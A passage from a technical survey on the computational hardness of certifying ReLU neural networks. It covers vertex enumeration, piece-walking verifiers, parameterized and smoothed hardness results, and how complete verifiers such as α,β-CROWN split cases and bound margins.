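The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of an unbounded polyhedron's vertices is complete. Tiwary first rotates the polyhedron so that no two vertices have the same height and it extends to infinity only downwards, which makes every horizontal slice bounded. Tiwary then slices the polyhedron at the height of each known vertex. If no vertex lies between two neighboring slices, every edge there runs from one slice to the other, and the part of the polyhedron between the slices is exactly their convex hull. If a vertex is missing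 from the list there, it lies outside the hull. A fast way to check whether the part between two slices equals their hull would therefore reveal any missing vertex between them. A linear program finds the highest vertex, and an extra slice far below the known vertices allows the same check for missing vertices beneath them.

PRIMA joins two parts of what was originally one polytope. Tiwary's theorem is about arbitrary pairs of polytopes, and its proof doesn't show that these special pairs are hard. PRIMA also keeps its groups small, so the number of dimensions and inequalities in each hull is bounded. NP-hardness describes how running time grows with instance size, so it can't explain why a group of four units takes minutes. The size of the intermediate vertex lists is a more likely reason.

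### Walking from one linear piece to the next

The linear pieces of a network fill the input region and neighbouring pieces share a facet, so a verifier can explore them by crossing one facet after another. GeoCert (Jordan et al., 2019) does this to find the distance from an input x₀ to the nearest input with a different label. It starts with the piece containing x₀ and keeps a queue of facets ordered by distance from x₀. At each step it takes the nearest facet. If this facet lies on the boundary where the label changes, its distance is the answer. Otherwise, GeoCert crosses it and adds the facets of the piece on the other side to the queue.

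GeoCert computes the distance to each facet with a linear or quadratic program, so it never lists vertices. It must visit every piece closer to x₀ than the nearest decision boundary, unless it can rule some out. Jordan and colleagues do this by bounding how fast the margin can change. If the margin on a facet is large, the label can't change anywhere near it, so GeoCert can leave that facet until later.

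On a network with 40 hidden units that distinguishes 1s from 7s, GeoCert averaged 4.0 seconds per image for box-shaped regions. Mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1, took 0.7 seconds. On a larger network, neither method finished within five minutes. Jordan and colleagues report that GeoCert had proved larger safe distances by then, for example 2.251 compared with 2.0. However, they tried mixed-integer programming only at the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it couldn't have returned a value between 2 and 4.

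*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer tool of this kind, which does list vertices, to prove that a physical system, such as a pendulum with a neural controller, settles at a rest point. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. If a ReLU network computes this quantity, checking that it is positive is almost the same problem as checking that a margin is positive.

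Hyperlyve first finds the pieces that the first layer creates, then divides each piece according to the second layer, and so on. Different processors can work on different pieces because the subdivisions don't affect one another. When Hyperlyve crosses a facet, it solves a small linear program to check that there is a full-dimensional piece on the other side. The program Qhull then computes the piece's facets and also returns its vertices. Hyperlyve evaluates the network at every vertex, which Yarbrough and colleagues say is generally faster than solving a linear program for each piece.

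They compare it with two other tools that find all the pieces. One is Relucent, and the other is RPM, which Vincent and Schwager (2022) introduced in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. These are some of the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Pieces | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander control | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
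| Aircraft taxiing | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin control | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speedup of more than 150 times, measured against Relucent on ACAS Xu. Their method is 44 times faster than RPM on ACAS Xu, but slightly slower than RPM on the lunar lander network. Still, it listed the vertices of more than six million polytopes in eight dimensions in under 16 minutes, so vertex enumeration needn't be a bottleneck when there are few inputs. It would be with many inputs, because the worst-case computation per piece grows exponentially with their number. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to be the better way to find facets as that number grows.

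### Testing the inference

The hardness of listing vertices does not by itself explain why certification is hard, even though certification depends on the vertices of a network's pieces.

Yarbrough and colleagues come close to this argument. They point out that checking positivity takes polynomial time if the input includes the vertices of every piece, and is coNP-complete if it doesn't. They conclude that finding the pieces and their vertices dominates the running time. But the inequalities of every piece would be enough, even without the vertices, because solving one linear program per piece would also settle the question in polynomial time. The problem is hard because there can be exponentially many pieces. Listing them all then makes the input exponentially longer, and the running time is polynomial only in the length of that longer input.

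The inference also fails because, as the first section explained, showing that certification is hard in this way would require translating the listing problem into certification, not the reverse. Three checks show that one kind of difficulty can occur without the other.

Listing vertices can be easy where certification is hard. The vertices of a cube are easy to list, yet maximising the Max-Cut network over them is NP-hard. The network's pieces have no vertices other than the cube's corners, because the inequalities that define the pieces all have the form xᵢ ≤ xⱼ, xᵢ ≥ 0 or xᵢ ≤ 1. If some coordinate of a point is strictly between 0 and 1, we can move it slightly up or down, along with every coordinate equal to it, and stay in the same piece. The point therefore lies between two others in that piece and isn't a vertex, so the hard part is still choosing among the corners.

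Conversely, certification can be easy even when listing the input region's vertices is hard. Listing vertices is NP-hard for the polyhedra in the proof of Khachiyan and colleagues. But if the input region is one of these polyhedra and the network has no unstable units on it, the margin is linear there, so solving a single linear program shows whether it is positive everywhere. If the margin has a minimum, this finds it without listing the vertices.

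Third, the theorem of Khachiyan and colleagues applies to unbounded polyhedra, while the input regions in robustness problems are bounded. Even if somebody found an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the vertices of every polytope, certification would still be NP-hard, because the reductions from 3-SAT and Max-Cut use boxes as their input regions.

The two problems are formally equally hard. Deciding whether a polyhedron has a vertex that is missing from a list is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a network has a counterexample, so each can be reduced to the other in polynomial time by way of 3-SAT. But the same is true of every pair of NP-complete problems, including ones that have nothing to do with geometry, so these reductions don't show that one problem is hard because the other is.

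Certification papers that cite Khachiyan and colleagues' theorem on listing vertices are hard to find, so attributing the hardness of certification to that theorem seems to be an easy mistake to make rather than an established one. Jordan and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both cite the Reluplex paper for the hardness of certification and don't mention the theorem on vertices. Yarbrough and colleagues base their own hardness results on a theorem by Murty and Kabadi. They describe it as a theorem about quadratic functions, so it doesn't directly cover their claim that checking positivity is hard for ReLU networks.

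That claim is nevertheless correct, and we can prove it with the network of Froese and colleagues for cuts with integer edge weights. We subtract the network's output from δ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where n is the number of inputs and 0 < δ < 1/n. If no cut has positive weight, the network's output is never positive, so the difference is positive everywhere except at the origin. If some cut has positive weight, its weight is at least 1 because the edge weights are integers. The difference is then negative when the inputs are 1 on one side of this cut and 0 on the other, and it stays negative when we scale these inputs down to fit into any box around the origin.

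### Listing every violation

One result of Khachiyan and colleagues does carry over to verifiers. By their Corollary 3, it is NP-hard to list all the vertices of a polytope that lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane, even though a linear program can easily find one. When a verifier works on a single activation pattern, the polytope is the piece of the input region with that pattern, and the hyperplane is where the margin is zero. The vertices on the negative side are the corners where the network fails.

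The hard polytopes can occur as pieces of a network. Give the network a ReLU unit with z = a·x − b for each inequality a·x ≤ b, and the polytope is the piece on which all these units are off. Another unit, with a constant large enough to keep it on throughout the input region, passes the linear margin through to the output. So a verifier can find one failing corner of such a piece in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, it can't always list all the failing corners in output-polynomial time.

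One failure is enough to show that a network isn't robust, so this doesn't make certification any harder. It matters to someone who wants a complete description of where a network fails, for example to repair it. Hyperlyve doesn't need a complete list, because it retrains the network on the counterexamples it finds and then checks the network again.

If the piece is a whole box, even listing all its failing corners is easy. We fix the coordinates one at a time, as in the algorithm for 0/1 polytopes, and after each choice compute the lowest margin the remaining coordinates allow. If that margin isn't negative, we abandon the choice. Every choice we keep leads to at least one failing corner, so the running time is polynomial in the number of failing corners and the number of inputs.

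## Do few inputs, approximate answers or random noise make the problem easier?

The reductions from 3-SAT and Max-Cut build networks with one input per variable or node, require an exact answer, and set every weight precisely. Relaxing the first condition by limiting the number of inputs makes shallow networks easier to certify, though the running time still grows very quickly with each extra input. Deep networks are hard to certify even with a single input. Relaxing the other two conditions, by accepting approximate answers or adding random noise to the weights, doesn't remove the worst-case hardness either.

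### Going through all the pieces

With one hidden layer of n units and a fixed number of inputs d, the first section's bound on the number of linear pieces grows like n^d. This is polynomial in n, so a verifier can solve a linear program on every piece.

Soltanalian does something similar with vertices, for networks with three inputs and 32 units. Each unit switches between active and inactive at a plane, and the cube of allowed inputs has six sides, which makes 38 planes. These planes divide the cube into pieces, and every vertex of a piece is a point where three of the planes meet. There are therefore at most C(38,3) = 8,436 candidates, compared with more than four billion activation patterns for 32 units. The program computes the candidates that exist, discards those outside the cube, and evaluates the network at the rest. The largest value is the exact maximum. On 44 of the networks,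 Soltanalian also ran a mixed-integer solver, which found the same maximum up to rounding errors.

The number of candidates rises steeply with the number of inputs. A layer of 1,000 units gives about 170 million candidates for three inputs and about 3 × 10^23 for ten.

For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that works layer by layer and stores each piece in a form much like a star set. The n units of the next layer cut a piece into at most about n^d smaller ones, and linear programs discard those that are empty or flat. After h hidden layers there are at most about n^(hd) pieces. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 units, this bound is about 10^51. Hyperlyve found fewer than 40,000 pieces in one of them, so the bound can be far above the actual number.

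### Can the number of inputs stay out of the exponent?

A running time of n^d is polynomial for each fixed d, but 2^d · n would be much better. With ten inputs (d = 10) and 1,000 units (n = 1,000), n^d is 10^30 and 2^d · n is about a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial in the size of the instance, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on d.

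Froese and colleagues prove that finding a counterexample is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for one hidden layer, so certification is unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in that number. W[1]-hard means at least as hard, in the fixed-parameter sense, as Clique, which asks whether a graph has k nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes about n^k steps. The conclusion about certification assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which amounts to saying that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable in k.

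This kind of hardness doesn't follow from NP-hardness. For example, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer is injective (never gives two different inputs the same output) is coNP-complete, yet an algorithm solves it in time (d+1)^d times a polynomial.

The usual reductions can't prove W[1]-hardness because their networks gain inputs as the formula or graph grows. Froese and colleagues need a network with only k inputs, however large the graph is. They start from a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. They assign one input to each colour and a whole number to each node. Setting an input to a node's number selects that node.

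Three ReLU units produce a narrow spike around a node's number w:

ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − 2·ReLU(8(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1).

This equals 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. Three more units per edge produce a similar spike as a function of the sum of two inputs, centred where that sum equals the sum of the edge's two node numbers. The node numbers are chosen to give each pair of nodes a different sum, so the sum identifies the edge. The network's output is the total of all the spikes.

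Suppose there are two colours, with red nodes numbered 1 and 2 and blue nodes numbered 4 and 8. Edges join 1 to 8 and 2 to 4.

| Red input | Blue input | Node spikes | Edge spike | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows select pairs joined by an edge and reach the highest possible output. The third row selects two nodes with no edge between them. In the last row, the sum matches an edge, but the inputs don't select any nodes.

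With k colours, there are k inputs and k(k−1)/2 pairs of inputs. Each input and each pair contributes at most 1, so the output is at most T = k + k(k−1)/2. If the output exceeds T − 1, every contribution must be positive. Each input is then close to the number of some node, and every two of these nodes are joined by an edge, so they form a clique. The maximum output is T if the graph has a clique of the required kind, and at most T − 1 otherwise. If the margin is defined as (T − 1/2) minus the output, the network is robust on a box containing all the node numbers exactly when there is no such clique.

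Each unit in this network has at most two non-zero input weights, and no weight is very large. So, as Froese and colleagues point out, assuming sparse connections and small weights doesn't make the problem easier.

The same result holds for zonotope containment. A zonotope made of n segments in d dimensions has at most about n^(d−1) vertices, so testing every vertex takes polynomial time for fixed d. Froese and colleagues turn the clique network into a pair of zonotopes by adding one input that replaces the constants. Deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in the other is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d.

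Extra layers appear to make the problem harder. W[1] is the first in a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. Finding a counterexample for a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs.

### One input is enough for deep networks

The bound n^(hd) has the depth h in its exponent, so it can be exponential even with one input (d = 1). Froese and colleagues prove that certification with one input is NP-hard if the depth is unlimited. In their proof, the network's input is a number whose digits specify which variables of a Boolean formula are true. The network extracts one digit per layer, then evaluates the formula in layers that can be wide.

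Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that four units per layer are enough. They encode each true/false assignment as a single number between 0 and 1 whose base-4 digits are 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four assignments become 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can't extract the first binary digit of a number, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2. In base 4, numbers whose first digit is 1 lie below 1/2 and those whose first digit is 3 start at 3/4, so the network's value for the digit can change gradually in the gap between them.

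The input can still be any real number between 0 and 1, not just one of the 2^n codes. Fractions caused the same problem in the reduction from 3-SAT, but here there is no room for a separate check on each variable. Bournez and colleagues instead apply a small network, two units wide, n times in a row. The result is zero only very close to the codes. Later layers can magnify small errors exponentially, so everywhere else the result must be large enough to outweigh the magnified errors. One of the four units in each layer carries the result forward while the others evaluate the clauses.

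Certification is therefore NP-hard for networks with one input and four units per layer. With one unit per layer, it takes polynomial time because the network computes a monotone function with polynomially many pieces. The complexity for two or three units per layer is unknown when the input can take any value between 0 and 1.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves NP-completeness at width four in another way, by building a network that simulates a Turing machine. So narrow layers alone don't make certification easy. The paper also shows that when the same network is applied repeatedly to its own output, it is undecidable whether some starting point ever reaches a given region.

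### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Froese and colleagues also claim that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method. They show that the exponent of n in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, even if the power of n is multiplied by an arbitrary function f(d). A running time of n^(d/2) would still be possible, but n^√d would not. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with m variables in 2^o(m) time, where o(m) stands for any function that grows more slowly than m.

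In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core without human input. Both companies' proofs are formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead work on understanding and presenting its result, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help.

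ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Refuting the strongest of these assumptions doesn't refute the other two. A running time such as 2^√n is 2^o(n), but it still outgrows every polynomial. Whether P = NP is therefore still an open question. The results on certification now stand as follows:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for exact certification | P ≠ NP | stands |
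| No algorithm in f(d) times polynomial time, even with one hidden layer | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | assumption false |
| With one input, the exponent must grow in proportion to the depth | ETH | assumption false |

The last two results no longer have proofs, but they may still be true. W[1]-hardness alone does not rule out a running time like n^√d, which for 100 inputs would be n^10 instead of n^100. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines which bounds based on ETH can still be proved under the weaker assumption, and proves seven of them for problems about graphs and families of sets.

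A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up certification. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms carry over to problems that we can translate into 3-SAT without making them much larger. For some graph problems, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, which is already too many. A formula for certification would have to describe the arithmetic on the weights as well as the activation pattern, so it would have many more variables than the network has units.

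In any case, OpenAI's algorithm improves on exhaustive search only for formulas too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that its fastest version is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

### Approximating the maximum output

A verifier could estimate the smallest margin, or the largest output, instead of computing it exactly, but Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. This result adds little to what we already knew about exact certification, because an estimate that is correct to within a constant factor has the same sign as the true value. Such an estimate would therefore answer the exact question of whether the maximum is positive.

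Max-Cut networks are a more informative case, because their output is never negative and the question is how large it can get. The maximum output is the number of edges in the largest cut. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a cut with at least about 0.878 times that many edges, so it also approximates the network's maximum output to within this factor.

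OpenAI's *A Direct Proof of Optimal Max-Cut Hardness* (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026) proves that approximating Max-Cut to within any larger constant factor is NP-hard. Researchers previously knew this only under the Unique Games Conjecture, which the same collection also proves. So unless P = NP, an efficient verifier can't always tell a network whose output reaches some threshold from one whose output stays below 88% of it. A 12% tolerance therefore doesn't make certification easy, even for these simple networks.

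Approximating the answer to within a fixed amount can also be hard, as Bournez and colleagues show for the minimum output of their networks with one input and four units per layer.

### Approximating the distance to the nearest failure

We might also estimate the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label. In 2018 Lily Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Manhattan version of this distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network with n units.

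When distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate, the clique network shows that even much cruder estimates are NP-hard to compute. We start at the origin, where the output is zero, and keep the margin as T − 1/2 minus the output. If the graph has a clique of the required kind, there is a failure within distance M, the largest node number; otherwise there is no failure anywhere. To ensure that a failure always exists, we subtract ReLU(x₁ − R) from the margin for some R much larger than M. Without a clique, the nearest failure is now farther away than R.

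An algorithm that approximates the distance to within a factor of R/M would therefore detect cliques. R takes only about log₂ R binary digits to write down, so R/M can be exponentially large in the length of the input. The construction uses an enormous constant, so we can't infer from it how hard the distance is to estimate for ordinary networks.

### Approximating the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that causes it. If the margin is 3 at some input and the margin's Lipschitz constant is 10, no failure can occur within a distance of 0.3 of that input. An upper bound on the constant therefore proves robustness, although a loose bound proves it only for a small region.

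Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to the other usual distances. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within any factor is NP-hard. This can be shown by passing the output of a network with one hidden layer through one more ReLU unit. If the original output is never positive, the new network always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise its output varies and the constant is positive. An approximation to within any factor would distinguish these two cases.

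The problem is easier for some special architectures, such as input-convex networks. All their weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can be found by solving 2d linear programs if distance is measured by the Manhattan distance, or 2^d if it is measured by the largest change to any coordinate. The second number is exponential in d, but the exponent on the number of units in the running time doesn't depend on d, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

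### Adding noise to the weights

The networks in the hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights. If certification is hard only for those exact weights, adding a little random noise should make it easy. Smoothed analysis studies the effect of such noise. An adversary picks the worst possible instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and we measure the average running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this method to explain why the simplex method is usually fast.

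Soltanalian applies this to exact certification and shows that noise doesn't help in general. Every weight and constant in the network receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the results are rounded to finitely many binary digits and kept between −2 and 2. The box of allowed inputs and the output threshold don't change.

The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network with four ReLU units per clause. As before, let a, b and c be the values of the clause's three terms. The clause contributes

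(2/3)·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

If every input is 0 or 1, each true term adds 1/3, and the last unit subtracts 1/3 for every true term after the first. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 however many of its terms are true, and an unsatisfied one contributes nothing. If every input is 0.5, each clause contributes −1/6, so this input no longer causes trouble. More generally, Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the network's output. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum over the box is therefore

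(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

This alone isn't enough to withstand noise. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that fails only one clause, which makes its maximum only 1/3 lower than a satisfiable formula's. The number of weights grows with m, so for large enough m the combined noise would exceed this difference.

Soltanalian therefore uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold of 19m/60 is halfway between these values, m/60 from each, so the gap now grows with the network.

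The next step is to bound how far the noise can move the output. Changing a weight or constant inside a ReLU unit moves the output by at most twice the change, wherever the input lies in the box. For the other weights and the final constant, the factor is at most 1. These factors add up to at most 23m across the network. At a noise level of σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, the average size of the change to a parameter is about 0.0004, so the bound on the output's movement averages about 0.009m. The distance to the threshold is about 0.017m.

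Because the bound adds up many independent changes, it is rarely far from its average. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for m = 64 clauses and shrinks exponentially as the number of clauses grows.

Suppose that an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average on these noisy networks. We could take a formula from Håstad's theorem, build its network, add noise, and run the verifier with a time limit well above that average. We could almost always use its answer to determine which kind of formula we started with. This would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, with a small probability of error, for every problem in NP. Soltanalian's theorem therefore assumes that some problem in NP has no such algorithm, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

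Soltanalian also checked numerically why the gap has to grow. In networks of 32 to 4,096 units with a growing gap, the noise level at which the bound guaranteed the right answer half the time stayed close to 0.0011. With a fixed gap, that noise level dropped from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 over the same range of network sizes.

The theorem concerns noise added to worst-case networks, not typical trained ones. Training might produce networks with large margins or few unstable units, and Soltanalian notes that the result doesn't rule out efficient algorithms for such networks. The noise is small, at about 0.05% of the largest weight the construction allows, so the theorem doesn't show what much stronger noise would do.

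## How do complete verifiers settle real instances?

Complete verifiers divide the activation patterns into cases and discard a case once a bound shows that the margin is positive throughout it. In the worst case they still have to check exponentially many cases, but on many networks a few splits are enough. Most tools begin with an attack, which follows the gradient of the margin downhill from several starting points to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, they have to prove that no counterexample exists.

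Three families of method organise this proof differently:

- Satisfiability-based search treats "on" and "off" as the truth values of a logical variable and looks for a consistent assignment that allows a counterexample.
- Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the search to a general-purpose optimisation program.
- Branch and bound with bound propagation computes a quick lower bound on the margin and splits on an unstable unit if the bound isn't positive.

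These verifiers need only the lowest margin or a lower bound on it, so none of them lists vertices, which the first section showed is unnecessary for finding either.

### Bounding the margin

Interval bounds take the least computation. Given a range for each input, a verifier finds the range of each z by adding the lowest possible values of its terms, then the highest. In the two-unit example from the first section, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2. The margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the outputs, so this method shows only that it is at least −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness.

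Intervals are loose because they don't capture how the units depend on one another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate this with the same two sums. Adding the sums gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding their intervals gives a range from −4 to 4. In a deep network, this looseness compounds from layer to layer.

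Bound propagation keeps track of the dependence by using linear functions instead of plain numbers. For an unstable unit whose z lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The graph of the ReLU meets this line at both ends and lies below it in between. The line λz is a lower bound for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 enclose the triangle from the section on listing vertices.

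To bound the margin of a whole network, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each output by its upper line if the coefficient is negative, and by a lower line if the coefficient is positive.
3. It writes each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain.
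4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

In the example, this gives the same lower bound on the margin as the triangles did, 0.5 − x₁, which can be as low as −0.5 on the square. This is better than −1.5 but still inconclusive.

The same procedure computes l and u for each unit deeper in the network, starting at that unit instead of at the margin. The whole computation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly.

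Adjusting the lower slopes can tighten the bound. Suppose a single input x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.1. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the bound is x + 0.1, which can be as low as −0.9. If the slopes are equal, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1, the exact minimum of the margin. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent.

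### Splitting the example into three cases

If the bound isn't positive, branch and bound picks an unstable unit and considers its "on" and "off" cases separately. The unit outputs exactly z when on and exactly 0 when off, so neither case needs the triangle for that unit.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on the first unit |
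| First off | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | settled |
| First on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on the second unit |
| First on, second off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | settled |
| Both on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | settled |

Three final cases cover the square, and the margin is at least 0.5 in each, so the network is robust. Three cases are enough for the four activation patterns because the case "first off" covers two of them. In a larger network, a case that the verifier settles while 50 units are still undecided covers up to 2^50 patterns.

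The bounds in the table hold on the whole square, but each case covers only part of it, and sometimes the verifier has to use this restriction. Suppose the lower bound in some case is x + 0.1 with x between −1 and 1, and the split requires x ≥ 0. On the full interval, this bound falls as low as −0.9. But where x ≥ 0, subtracting a non-negative multiple of x can only lower the bound, so x + 0.1 − βx is also a valid lower bound for every β ≥ 0. With β = 1, it is 0.1 everywhere. α,β-CROWN adjusts such multipliers together with the slopes, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case.

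The search always ends because the network has finitely many units to split on. Once every unit is fixed, the margin is linear, and a linear program finds its exact minimum for that case. If the minimum is zero or negative, the point where it occurs is a counterexample.

### The same search in the other two families

A mixed-integer program gives each unstable unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. With y as the unit's output, the constraints are

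y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so it is off. The solver starts by allowing every value of a between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Together, the two upper limits on y are then weakest at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of the triangle, so the solver starts from the same relaxation as bound propagation.

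In the two-unit example, the linear program's minimum is again −0.5. The inputs that attain it include (1, 0), where both units have a = 3/4 and y = 1.5, although their true outputs are 1. Because 3/4 is neither 0 nor 1, the solver splits on one of the a variables and goes through the same cases as the table. A linear program uses all the constraints at once, so in deeper networks its bound can be tighter than one from bound propagation, but it takes longer to compute.

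Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is an early satisfiability-based verifier. It runs the simplex method on the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLU conditions, then repairs violated ReLU conditions one at a time, splitting on a unit only if the repairs keep failing. The simplex method moves from vertex to vertex, but Reluplex stops as soon as it finds a point that meets all the conditions or shows that none exists. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the newer Marabou 2.0 turns part of this search into continuous optimisation by minimising the total violation of the ReLU conditions.

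NeuralSAT, another tool in this family, uses clause learning, a technique from programs that solve 3-SAT. When it rules out a case, it records which unit states were responsible. In the example, the case "first on, second off" is ruled out because the margin stays at or above 0.5 whenever the second unit is off, whatever the first unit does. The tool can then record that every counterexample needs the second unit to be on. This doesn't shorten the search with only two units, but in a large search the recorded fact applies in every other branch and can eliminate many cases.

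In practice the families overlap. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming, with l and u computed by bound propagation.

### What makes an instance slow

With k unstable units, the search has at most 2^k final cases, since units that are always on or always off throughout the region never need a split. Enlarging the region usually makes more units unstable. Splitting can reduce the number of unstable units, because fixing one unit may narrow the ranges of others enough to make them stable.

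*Relusplitter*, a set of test problems by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of unstable units by making them more numerous without changing what the network computes. One way to do this is to replace a unit that is always on, and therefore outputs z, by

ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

This formula also equals z for every constant t, but if t lies inside the range of z, it contains two unstable units where the original had none. In the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the Relusplitter instances, and the runner-up on these instances settled 35.0%. So the difficulty of verification depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

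The choice of split matters because splitting a unit with little influence on the margin leaves almost the same problem on both sides, which doubles the work. Some verifiers try several candidates, compute quick bounds for both halves of each, and keep the most promising one. If the network has few inputs, it can be better to cut the input box in half instead. Every unit's range then shrinks, and after enough cuts most units are stable. With thousands of inputs, halving the range of one changes very little.

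Tighter bounds settle cases earlier but take longer to compute. The developers of α,β-CROWN report in the contest paper by Kaulen and colleagues that their Clip-and-Verify method tightens bounds. It removes parts of the input region that an earlier bound has settled and recomputes the units' ranges on what remains. This more than halved the total running time on networks that prove the stability of a control system.

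Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. For the two-unit example, the joint inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the section on listing vertices is one. It raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5, so no split is necessary. α,β-CROWN also derives cutting planes from its own search. Suppose it has ruled out every counterexample for which units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off. In terms of the 0/1 variables, this means

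a₁ + a₂ + (1 − a₃) ≤ 2,

and the inequality tightens the bounds in other branches too. It contains the same information as a clause that NeuralSAT would learn.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also use certified training to make a network easier to verify. Certified training computes the loss from the scores of each image, as ordinary training does, and also from the worst scores that the bounds allow on a box around the image. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to narrow the bounds, which tends to leave fewer units unstable.

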